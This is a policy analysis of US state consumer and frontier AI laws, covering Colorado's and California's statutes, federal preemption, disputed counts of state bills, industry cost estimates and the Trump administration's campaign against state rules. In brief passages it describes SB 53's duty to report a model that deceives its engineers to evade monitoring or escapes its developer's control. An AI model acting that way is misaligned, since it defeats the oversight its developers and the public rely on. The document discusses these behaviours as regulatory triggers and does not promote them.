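# Do State Consumer AI Laws Help or Hinder the Governance of Advanced AI Risk?

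## What are consumer AI laws and frontier AI laws, and how could one affect the other?

US states have passed two kinds of law on artificial intelligence (AI). Consumer AI laws address harms that AI systems cause individuals today, such as discrimination by a hiring tool or deception by a chatbot that passes for a person. Frontier AI laws impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, because those models could contribute to a disaster that kills or injures many people. Congress has passed only narrow AI statutes, so the states write most of the AI-specific rules that American companies face. Legislators, companies and advocates disagree about whether the consumer laws make it easier or harder to govern catastrophic risk.

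Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a Denver employer that uses software to score job applications in February 2027 must post a notice saying so. If the employer rejects an applicant whom the software ranked low, it must explain to her in plain language within 30 days what part the software played and how she can find out which kinds of personal data it used. She can correct wrong data and, where this is commercially reasonable, ask a trained person with the power to reverse the decision to reconsider it. The act gives her no new right to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and if the attorney general thinks the employer can fix the violation, the employer usually has 60 days to do so.

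The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a company to report when a very large model deceives its engineers to get around their monitoring, if this happens in ordinary use rather than in a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public may never learn of the incident, because the report is exempt from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries.

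### Whom each kind of law binds, and when

Consumer AI laws fall mainly on the deployer, the company that uses an AI system on or for other people. Colorado's law also covers the developer, the company that builds the system, but mostly requires it to give the deployer adequate documentation. The law sets no minimum size for either. SB 53 applies only to developers that train a frontier model, which the act defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, considered SB 53 unusual for this focus on developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

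Consumer laws protect one person at a time, while frontier laws aim at catastrophic risk. Consumer laws usually cover consequential decisions, which seriously affect access to a job, a loan, a home, health care, schooling or something similar. Legislators have worried most about algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unlawfully treats or affects a protected group unequally. Colorado's original 2024 act addressed this with a duty of care and impact assessments. The 2026 replacement relies on notice and recourse and leaves discrimination itself to the state's existing civil-rights law. Among frontier laws, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model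 giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), all the current state bills set their thresholds in roughly this range.

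The two laws also have different triggers. Colorado's duties apply when software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about a person and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking candidates. SB 53's duties apply when a developer trains a large enough model, releases it, uses it inside the company, or discovers a critical safety incident, the law's term for an event that a developer must report. A large developer can therefore break SB 53 with a model that no customer has ever used.

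State attorneys general can enforce both consumer and frontier AI laws. Colorado's attorney general treats a violation of the state's consumer AI law as a deceptive trade practice under its Consumer Protection Act. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, of up to $1 million per violation, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

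Chatbot and child-safety laws fall between consumer and frontier AI laws. They target consumer harms. For example, California's companion-chatbot statute, SB 243, requires operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services. But these laws apply to conversations rather than decisions about someone's job or loan, and the company that runs the chatbot often also trained the model. SB 243 also requires operators to publish a safety protocol, as large frontier developers must. Some statutes combine consumer and frontier rules. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by a group that speaks for startups, Connecticut's SB 5 covers frontier developers, chatbots and youth safety in one act. Enforcement also varies more among chatbot laws, since Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies.

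### How federal law can displace state law

Federal law can displace both kinds of state law through preemption, which rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), divides preemption into express and implied forms.

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court used that clause to set aside California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

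Implied preemption comes from a federal law's structure and purpose, and it takes several forms:

- Field preemption: federal regulation fills a whole subject and leaves the states no room, as with the registration of immigrants.
- Impossibility preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, as when a state demands a warning on a drug label that federal law forbids the maker to change.
- Obstacle preemption: a state law frustrates a federal goal, which is how Honda defeated a state-law claim about car safety in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

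On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt those laws.

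Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, as the federal health-privacy rules do. A ceiling also overrides stricter state laws, as the federal cigarette-labeling act does. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal act leaves in force. Duke Sanford's *Understanding Federal Preemption* gives the Fair Housing Act as an example.

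The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its savings clauses would preserve state rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and generally applicable laws. As introduced, it therefore threatened laws like SB 53 far more than laws like Colorado's. In November, Trahan released an outline that would replace the bar with a federal minimum that states could exceed. She has not yet released the full text.

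Savings clauses do not always protect state law from preemption. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court relied on one to hold that the federal act did not expressly preempt the claim against Honda, but still found implied preemption. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court applies this presumption unevenly and has withheld it in areas, such as shipping, where the federal government has long been active. Hiring and lending look more like traditional subjects of state law than bioweapons and stolen model weights do. If judges agree, frontier laws would start from a weaker position against preemption than consumer laws, though this is an inference from older cases that did not involve AI.

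### Five claimed links

Because attorneys general enforce both kinds of law, consumer cases could prepare them for frontier ones. A lawyer who has spent two years reading software documentation with a technologist hired for that work is better prepared to question a frontier developer. Skeptics reply that staff time is limited, and that experience spotting missing notices is little help in judging a developer's tests for biological-weapons risk. Colorado's legislature gave its law department $46,190 for the 2026 act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position, which would give staff little experience. Staffing and case records would settle the question. If consumer work builds capacity, the staff and money it brings in should later go to frontier cases. If it takes staff and money away from frontier work, frontier reports will wait while consumer cases proceed. Few such records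 exist yet because Colorado's act applies from January 2027, and its attorney general first reports on enforcement in January 2028.

Consumer AI laws could affect frontier AI laws through legal precedent. If a court upholds a disclosure duty in a consumer statute, a state can more safely write a similar duty into a frontier law, and drafters can reuse definitions that courts and companies already understand. Engine describes a ruling that points this way, in which a federal court declined to block California's law on disclosing training data after a major developer challenged it. A defeat would also carry over. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and a broad judgment against the state could have weakened AI laws unrelated to hiring. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on those suits, so the risk remains hypothetical. Researchers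 could test this link by checking whether frontier statutes repeat the wording of consumer statutes and, once someone challenges a frontier law, which consumer rulings judges cite and for which side.

Consumer bills might build political support for frontier bills by getting legislators and voters used to the idea of regulating AI. They might also use up committee time and a governor's willingness to fight the technology industry. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by state representative Doug Fiefia, is a small test because it combined frontier AI duties with a child-protection plan for chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The child-safety provisions may have helped in committee, but they did not save the bill.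 Counting the states that pass both kinds of law would reveal little about whether one helps the other, because a legislature willing to pass one is probably willing to pass both. Better evidence comes from sessions in which the same sponsor, committee or governor handled both bills, and the record shows either a trade, such as a leader dropping the frontier bill to rescue the consumer bill, or that one bill won votes for the other.

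The **patchwork argument** holds that differing state AI laws burden companies so much that Congress should replace them with one national rule. In the hindering version, the number and variety of consumer bills make this complaint persuasive, and the resulting federal law displaces frontier laws too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a single standard at a December 2026 panel and warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. In the helping version, pressure from the states makes companies want a national rule and gives Congress something to copy. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier state efforts, endorsed the Illinois frontier bill as a kind of "reverse federalism," in which a few large states set the national standard. It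 is less clear that consumer laws exert the same useful pressure as frontier laws. Evidence for either version would include which laws supporters of preemption complain about and which laws their bills would displace. The FRONTIER Act as introduced fits the hindering version poorly because it spared most consumer laws, although its drafters may have spared them precisely because they are popular.

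Consumer and frontier AI laws could affect each other through the coalitions behind them. Civil-rights groups, unions, parents and people worried about catastrophe can combine their allies. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a Senate analysis of SB 53, lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy group, and Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI. The groups can also compete for the same legislators and disagree over which harms deserve attention. Industry can then offer one side what it wants and leave the other out. Such an offer could follow the division Fiefia described on the December panel. He opposed broad preemption, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government while states keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Sponsor lists, joint letters and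 testimony show who works together in ordinary times. A harder test is whether consumer advocates still defend state frontier laws when a federal bill would leave consumer laws alone, and whether safety advocates would do the same for consumer laws.

### The main laws by date

Frontier AI laws:

- California, SB 53: September 29, 2025
- New York, Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act: December 2025
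- Illinois, SB 315: 2026

Consumer AI laws, including those on chatbots:

- New York City, Local Law 144: 2021
- Colorado, SB 24-205: 2024
- California, SB 243: October 13, 2025
- Colorado, SB 26-189: May 14, 2026
- Oregon, SB 1546: 2026
- Washington, HB 2225: 2026
- Connecticut, SB 5 (also covers frontier developers): 2026

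## Do the counts of state AI bills show a patchwork?

Supporters of federal preemption usually begin the patchwork argument by citing the number of state AI bills. During the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected, they said that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in one year. In March 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, put the figure at 1,200 and described fifty states heading in fifty directions, as Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, recounts in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). These counts of bills are accurate, but companies have to comply only with the bills that become law and apply to them. Several researchers have tried to count these laws.

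### Who counts, and what they count

The most quoted trackers belong to MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that MultiState follows bills for hundreds of clients with different interests and pools what they consider AI policy. MultiState therefore has no single search term, and its total includes bills on study committees, money for AI education, driverless cars and facial recognition. It also includes "right to compute" bills and regulatory sandboxes, which loosen rules. New York and several other states often need two companion bills to produce one law. MultiState counts New York's pairs as two bills introduced but one law enacted, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

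The total depends heavily on how a tracker defines an AI bill. On March 20, 2026, NCSL's tracker showed just over 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). MultiState listed 1,561 bills in 45 states, according to a copy of its page that Longterm Wiki saved the same day.

Other groups count more broadly or more narrowly. *Debunking The Deregulators* (2025), by Ben Winters and Ethan Weiland of the Consumer Federation of America, uses a Vanderbilt University database compiled from legislative records. It also cites a tracker by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which lists only bills that bind private organizations and apply across sectors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers bills that could affect how private companies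 develop or use AI. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts enacted AI laws and keeps data-center laws separate, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The industry's preferred tally comes from a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which used NCSL data for *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025).

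Their figures for 2025 are:

| Source | Counted up to | Bills introduced | Bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | End of year | 1,208 | 145 |
| CCIA, from NCSL data | July 10 | 1,134 | 131 |
| Winters and Weiland, from Vanderbilt data | August 11 | 1,065 | 219 |
| Brennen | End of year | – | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | October | 210 | 20, including some awaiting signature |
| Winters and Weiland, from the IAPP tracker | July | 56 | 6 |

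The industry group CCIA published its tally in late November 2025 from data that NCSL had last updated on July 10, before California's governor signed most of that year's bills. The tally therefore counts three AI laws in California and omits SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI. A week earlier, MultiState had listed eight new California laws that put duties on companies, including SB 53.

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 but, at least by midyear, had enacted slightly fewer. MultiState's March count of bills already exceeded its total for all of 2025. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. His count predates California's September signings. Those include SB 947, which restricts employers' reliance on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and SB 1119, which requires independent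 child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

### From 1,000 bills to a few dozen laws

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills behind the headline figure for *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025). He estimated that about 40% were not really about AI. Of the rest, about 90% put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. He also noted that about 80% of proposed state bills never become law. Applied in turn to 1,000 bills, his percentages give:

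- 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 bills that are about AI
- 600 × 0.1 = 60 bills with specific duties for developers
- 60 × 0.2 = 12 laws

The first two lines follow from Adler's figures, because his 90% is a share of the bills that are about AI. The third assumes that bills with duties for developers pass as often as other bills, but they may pass more or less often. Companies have more reason to fight a bill that binds them, and in the table above only about 10% of the bills in the two narrow trackers passed, compared with 21% in the Vanderbilt data. At 10%, the 60 bills would produce six laws. In Colorado, however, a larger share passed. CAID (2026), which tracks that state's AI legislation, counted 38 bills mainly about AI, and 13 of them, about a third, have become law. Passage rates also vary by state. In CCIA's tally, Texas enacted 12 of 80 bills and New York 5 of 131.

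MultiState's list includes ten 2025 laws with duties for developers, which is close to Adler's twelve, although errors in his three percentages could have cancelled out. The more serious limitation is that Adler counted only laws that bind developers. His second step removes laws that bind an employer, insurer or school that uses AI, as many consumer AI laws do. MultiState found 16 more 2025 laws with duties for deployers, which brings the total to 26 of the 136 enacted at that point. Most of the other 110 deal with particular misuses, especially deepfakes, or bind only public agencies, and some contain no mandate.

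Hayden avoided the problem of failed bills by counting only enacted laws. He collected 276 AI-related laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025, mainly from NCSL and MultiState data, and left out laws on driverless vehicles. Only 33, or 12%, contained rules specific to developers or deployers, and those came from 12 states. Another 82 concerned deepfakes and 43 were budget measures, though he placed some laws in several categories.

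Hayden's results are hard to reconcile with MultiState's, which list 26 laws from 13 states for 2025 alone, so he must have used a narrower definition. There is no agreed test for when a law regulates AI companies. For example, MultiState counts Oregon's 2025 extension to software of its rule on who may use the title "nurse", but someone else might not. Still, both recounts put the number in the dozens.

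People on both sides of the preemption debate accept this. Dean Ball, an early critic of state AI bills who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, wrote in *What's up with the States?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that only "several dozen" of the 1,000 bills proposed substantive regulation, though he added that this was still a lot of potential regulation. Hayden, whose memo disputes Sacks, does not object to a federal standard that preempts state law narrowly.

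Winters and Weiland also disputed the claim that California and New York would write the country's AI rules. They found that 62% of the 219 laws in the Vanderbilt data came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because most of those laws put no duties on companies. Their observation that AI bills made up only about 0.4% of all state bills is weaker still, because a single badly drafted law can cost a company a great deal, however many other bills legislators write.

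### Consumer laws make up nearly all of what is left

SB 53 is the only frontier law among MultiState's 26. The other 25 mostly address present harms from technologies such as chatbots that talk to children, software that denies insurance claims, and algorithms that help landlords fix rents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 came after MultiState finished its list. Connecticut's SB 5 reaches frontier developers only through whistleblower protections for their employees, according to Brennen. For the first half of 2026, he counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI.

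The proportions are similar among bills introduced. The Future of Privacy Forum sorted the 2025 bills by subject: 2.9% concerned frontier or foundation models, 5.4% were in a separate AI safety category, 11.7% concerned automated decisions and other high-risk uses, and 9.6% concerned employment. In *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, University of Florida researchers found that the most common theme was the government's own use of AI, with 223 bills. Consumer protection came second, with 113 bills according to the American Enterprise Institute's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later*.

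If the case for preemption rests on the number of state laws, it rests almost entirely on consumer laws. Most of the consumer laws that pass are narrow. According to Ball, bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 discrimination act reached nearly 20 states, but MultiState found that none became law in 2025. Ball was "much more alarmed" by narrow new limits on AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada than by the frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose drafters he thought understood what developers can actually do.

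### Duties that conflict and duties that add up

Defenders of the patchwork argument can accept all these numbers and reply that a few laws are enough if they come from states that no national company can leave. Jordan Crenshaw and Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, argue in a 2025 article that nationwide businesses are effectively "bound by the most restrictive state laws." This is a good answer to the counting argument, because California and Texas alone account for 12 of MultiState's 26 laws, and few AI companies could do without customers in either state.

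The reply works differently for duties that conflict, where a company cannot obey one without breaking the other, and duties that add up, where it can obey both but has to do more work. The Chamber's argument depends on the second kind, because a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest one only if no other state forbids what the strictest one requires. CCIA made the stronger claim, predicting that each state might pass two or three AI laws a year, each in conflict with some other state's law, until companies had to choose which states to leave. But it named no pair of laws that conflict in this way. Adler had already asked critics to point out contradictions directly instead of implying them through the number of bills.

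Frontier laws offer little support for CCIA's claim. The RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, less time than SB 53 usually allows. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, except SB 53's shorter one for when lives are in danger. The Illinois law adds yearly outside audits, which the other two states do not forbid.

States can impose similar consumer duties, as three 2025 health insurance laws do. Nebraska and Maryland bar insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm, and Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions. An insurer that has a qualified person make every denial meets the core requirement of all three laws. Maryland also requires audits and performance reviews, which cost money but don't conflict with the other two laws.

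Hiring comes closer to a conflict. Illinois prohibits employers from discriminating through predictive software, including by using stand-ins for race such as zip codes. Texas prohibits discriminatory uses of AI but specifies that unequal results alone do not prove intent. An employer can comply with both laws by dropping zip codes from its software. If it instead raised some applicants' scores because of their race to even out the results, it could face a claim of intentional discrimination in Texas, but Illinois does not require adjusting scores this way.

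Sometimes one state bans a product that another allows. Utah permits mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and follow rules on advertising and data. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including over the internet. A company can obey both laws by blocking users in Illinois, but then it cannot sell one product nationwide. Ball raises a different problem with the Illinois law, asking how a general-purpose chatbot could comply when a user says he is lonely and wants help with his mood. The company would have that problem even if Illinois were the only state with an AI law.

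Schruers offered the best candidate for a true conflict at the December 2026 panel. Keith reports that he pointed to online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep. Companion-chatbot laws could make this worse, since Brennen found that Republican-backed versions tend to require stronger age checks. A company may be able to check a document and then delete it, but that would not work if one state required proof of the check and another prohibited keeping it. This problem does not involve frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not have solved it, because its savings clauses leave protections for minors to the states.

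Differing definitions are a more common burden than contradictions. California's companion-chatbot law exempts customer-service bots, while Maine's law covers any chatbot in commerce that might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. A retailer with a support bot has to read both laws to learn that only one applies. The same disclosure might satisfy a dozen states, but the retailer still has to check each state's law, and those laws can change every session. When CCIA (2026) released its yearly review of state laws, it complained of differences in definitions, obligations and enforcement. Engine makes the same complaint on behalf of startups, and it is easier to defend than the complaint about contradictions. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), advises companies to plan for 50 different frameworks. That is prudent advice, but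 it overstates the present number, since many states have passed no law that binds private users of AI.

### What the cost estimates measure

If state duties mostly add to one another, the patchwork argument depends on how much they cost. The Common Sense Institute projected that Colorado's 2024 act would lose the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber used the same approach and a commercial economic model to estimate the effect of Colorado's requirements on the whole country. If the rules slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17%, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If they lowered productivity by 1%, as the Common Sense Institute assumed for Colorado, it could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP.

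The jobs estimate rises almost eightfold from one assumption to the other, so the result depends largely on the model's inputs. Those inputs are based on a Colorado law that the state replaced before it took effect. Most importantly, the Chamber modeled the same rule in every state rather than a patchwork. A federal law with Colorado's original requirements would produce the same losses, and a patchwork of mild laws might produce almost none. The estimate is evidence, though weak, about the cost of strict discrimination rules.

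The Chamber also says that new rules from California's privacy regulator will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. That sum covers privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as rules on algorithms, so AI accounts for only part of it. The Chamber suggests that 29.2 million small businesses outside California would have to absorb significant costs to operate in all markets, but many of them, such as the coffee shop it gives as an example, have few or no customers in California. It also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. That worry matters politically even if the costs turn out to be small.

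CCIA's larger claim is that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The smaller of the claim's two parts, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA takes a 15% productivity gain among workers who use AI and assumes, without citing evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. It multiplies the two to get 3%, which it applies to $1.3 trillion in contracts for professional services.

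The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or roughly $660 billion in that year. It multiplies each year's gain by 17.3%, federal revenue's usual share of GDP, and adds up the ten years. But CCIA treats the whole gain Penn Wharton forecast from AI as the effect of preemption. That is right only if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws stayed in force. If those laws held back a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. Applying the 20% that CCIA assumes for contractors would reduce the $561 billion to roughly $100 billion.

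Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) made the same argument but put the savings at up to $269 billion. The contracting part later fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because CCIA lowered its estimate of how much AI helps workers. The tax part rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because CCIA switched to another forecast and let the gains grow from year to year. Neither change had anything to do with state law. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate would fail even if a neutral body had produced it.

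Opponents of preemption have not measured the costs much better. An essay on the New York State Senate's website calls them modest, and trivial for trillion-dollar companies. This is plausible for the few companies that SB 53 binds most heavily, but not for a regional lender or a ten-person startup, which has to pay a lawyer to read the same statutes as Google. A useful estimate would compare the cost of complying with the laws states have passed to that of complying with one plausible federal rule, separately for small and large firms. Neither the Chamber nor CCIA made that comparison.

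The Chamber's numbers also come entirely from consumer and privacy rules. Yet the same article asks Congress to block sweeping AI proposals like those in New York, and complains about a bill then awaiting that state's governor's decision, apparently the RAISE Act, which places no obligations on a coffee shop. The Chamber had no estimate of what frontier laws cost and used the cost of consumer laws to argue against both kinds of law.

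## Did consumer AI laws cause the federal campaign against state AI laws?

Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have tried since May 2025 to override state AI laws. They began with legislation, and when that failed they turned to an executive order, a lawsuit and an agency statement. If consumer laws provoked this campaign, they have endangered frontier laws too, because several of these measures apply to both. The table shows which state laws the campaign's leaders named as the problem at each step.

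| Date | Step | State laws named as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | None in the text; supporters cited the number of state bills |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves preemption out of the annual defense bill | None; Trump complained about unnamed states |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Colorado's SB 24-205 |
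| February 12, 2026 | The White House writes to Utah's Senate majority leader | Utah's HB 286 |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for Congress | None |
| April 2026 | xAI and the Justice Department go to court | Colorado's SB 24-205 |
| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a policy statement | Colorado's act, which the state had by then rewritten |

### From the moratorium to the executive order

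The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." The last phrase describes the hiring and lending software that consumer AI laws cover. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law, although California's legislature had passed one in 2024 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

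Senators changed the proposed freeze so that states would risk federal broadband money if they enforced their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then led the effort to remove the freeze. She objected that it would leave children and creative artists exposed before Congress had passed its own protections. Almost every senator voted with her.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the defense bill. Trump backed them and complained that some states were trying to build diversity ideology into AI models. The leaders could not find enough support and dropped the idea in December. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts at least two failed attempts before the executive order.

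The White House prepared an alternative while Congress was still considering the defense bill. A draft order that leaked on November 19 already contained a broadband penalty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Its drafters criticized Colorado's discrimination act and SB 53, California's frontier law, which they dismissed as burdensome reporting rules based on speculation about catastrophe. The version Trump signed mentions only Colorado's act.

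In the signed order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states make companies embed ideological bias in their models, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. His only example was for the complaint about bias. It was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he claimed "may even force AI models to produce false results."

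He then gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution.
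- Commerce also had 90 days to announce that states with laws on the list could not receive part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants unless states agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
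- The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

The provisions on reporting and disclosure apply to frontier laws at least as well as to consumer laws. California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. So Trump gave his agencies tools to use against SB 53, even though he had stopped naming it.

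The order's exceptions apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and he left room for other exceptions later. The order does not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list.

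### The March 2026 framework

That proposal for Congress became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations that names no state law. It would let states keep:

- laws of general application, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud,
- zoning powers over where companies build AI infrastructure,
- rules for the state government's own use of AI.

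The White House also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration considers inherently interstate and a matter of foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal, states also could not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

The ban on regulating development would affect frontier laws most, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate little else. The limit on burdening lawful uses of AI would threaten parts of consumer laws. For example, an employer can usually reject a job applicant without explaining why, so Colorado's duty to explain a rejection that involved software could count as an extra burden on using AI. Ordinary discrimination law would remain in force, since it applies to employers whether or not they use software.

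Congress would do little to replace the frontier laws. The White House asked it to ensure that national-security agencies understand what frontier models can do and plan for the risks, but recommended no new regulator. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reports that Trump's framework does not address the most catastrophic risks, such as AI agents that escape control. Some safety advocates asked Blackburn and other Republicans to press for more.

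### Colorado in court

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 act. The company made six claims under the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. It objected in particular that the act prohibited algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

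The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Whitford (2026), in *US DOJ targets Colorado after Trump urges state AI law crackdown*, called this the department's first concrete step since Trump's order. The department argued that the act made companies look for unequal results and correct them, even if nobody had intended to discriminate and no court had found a violation. It said companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability, so the state would be pushing them into the kind of unequal treatment that the Constitution forbids. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil-rights division, accused states of making companies infect their products with "woke DEI ideology," according to the Justice Department (2026).

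This argument and the procedure that the department used to join the case work only against a law about discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance, and the judge let the department join the same day. SB 53 does not deal with race or sex, so the department would need another argument and another way into court. xAI's claims about speech and interstate commerce could be reused more easily against a frontier law.

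### The FTC's theory

The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed policy statement, more than three months after Trump's deadline. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the statement directly to the executive order.

The theory is that customers expect a model to answer accurately and pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal. This deception would violate section 5 of the FTC Act even if the company were trying to obey a state law. A state law that requires such steering would therefore conflict with federal law and be preempted.

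By July 2026, Colorado's AI act was a poor example of a state law that makes companies change what their models produce. A revision had removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and none of the remaining notice and recourse duties requires such changes. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) nonetheless used the "recently revised" act to illustrate the problem.

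The commission also conceded that a company could avoid deceiving customers by truthfully disclosing its model's aims. This weakens the case for preemption, because a company that does so can obey both the state law and the FTC Act. The commission would then have to show that the state law obstructs a federal goal, which is harder. EPIC (2026) denies that the FTC can preempt state law at all, and also objects that the commission has not shown that obeying state laws deceives anyone.

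The theory would have little effect on frontier laws even if courts accepted it, because publishing a safety plan or reporting a stolen model does not change the answers a developer's model gives customers.

### Has the campaign blocked a law or withheld money?

No court had ruled on the merits of the Colorado case by mid-November 2026, and the FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of that month. The ruling that left California's training-data law in force came in a suit brought by a developer, not the administration.

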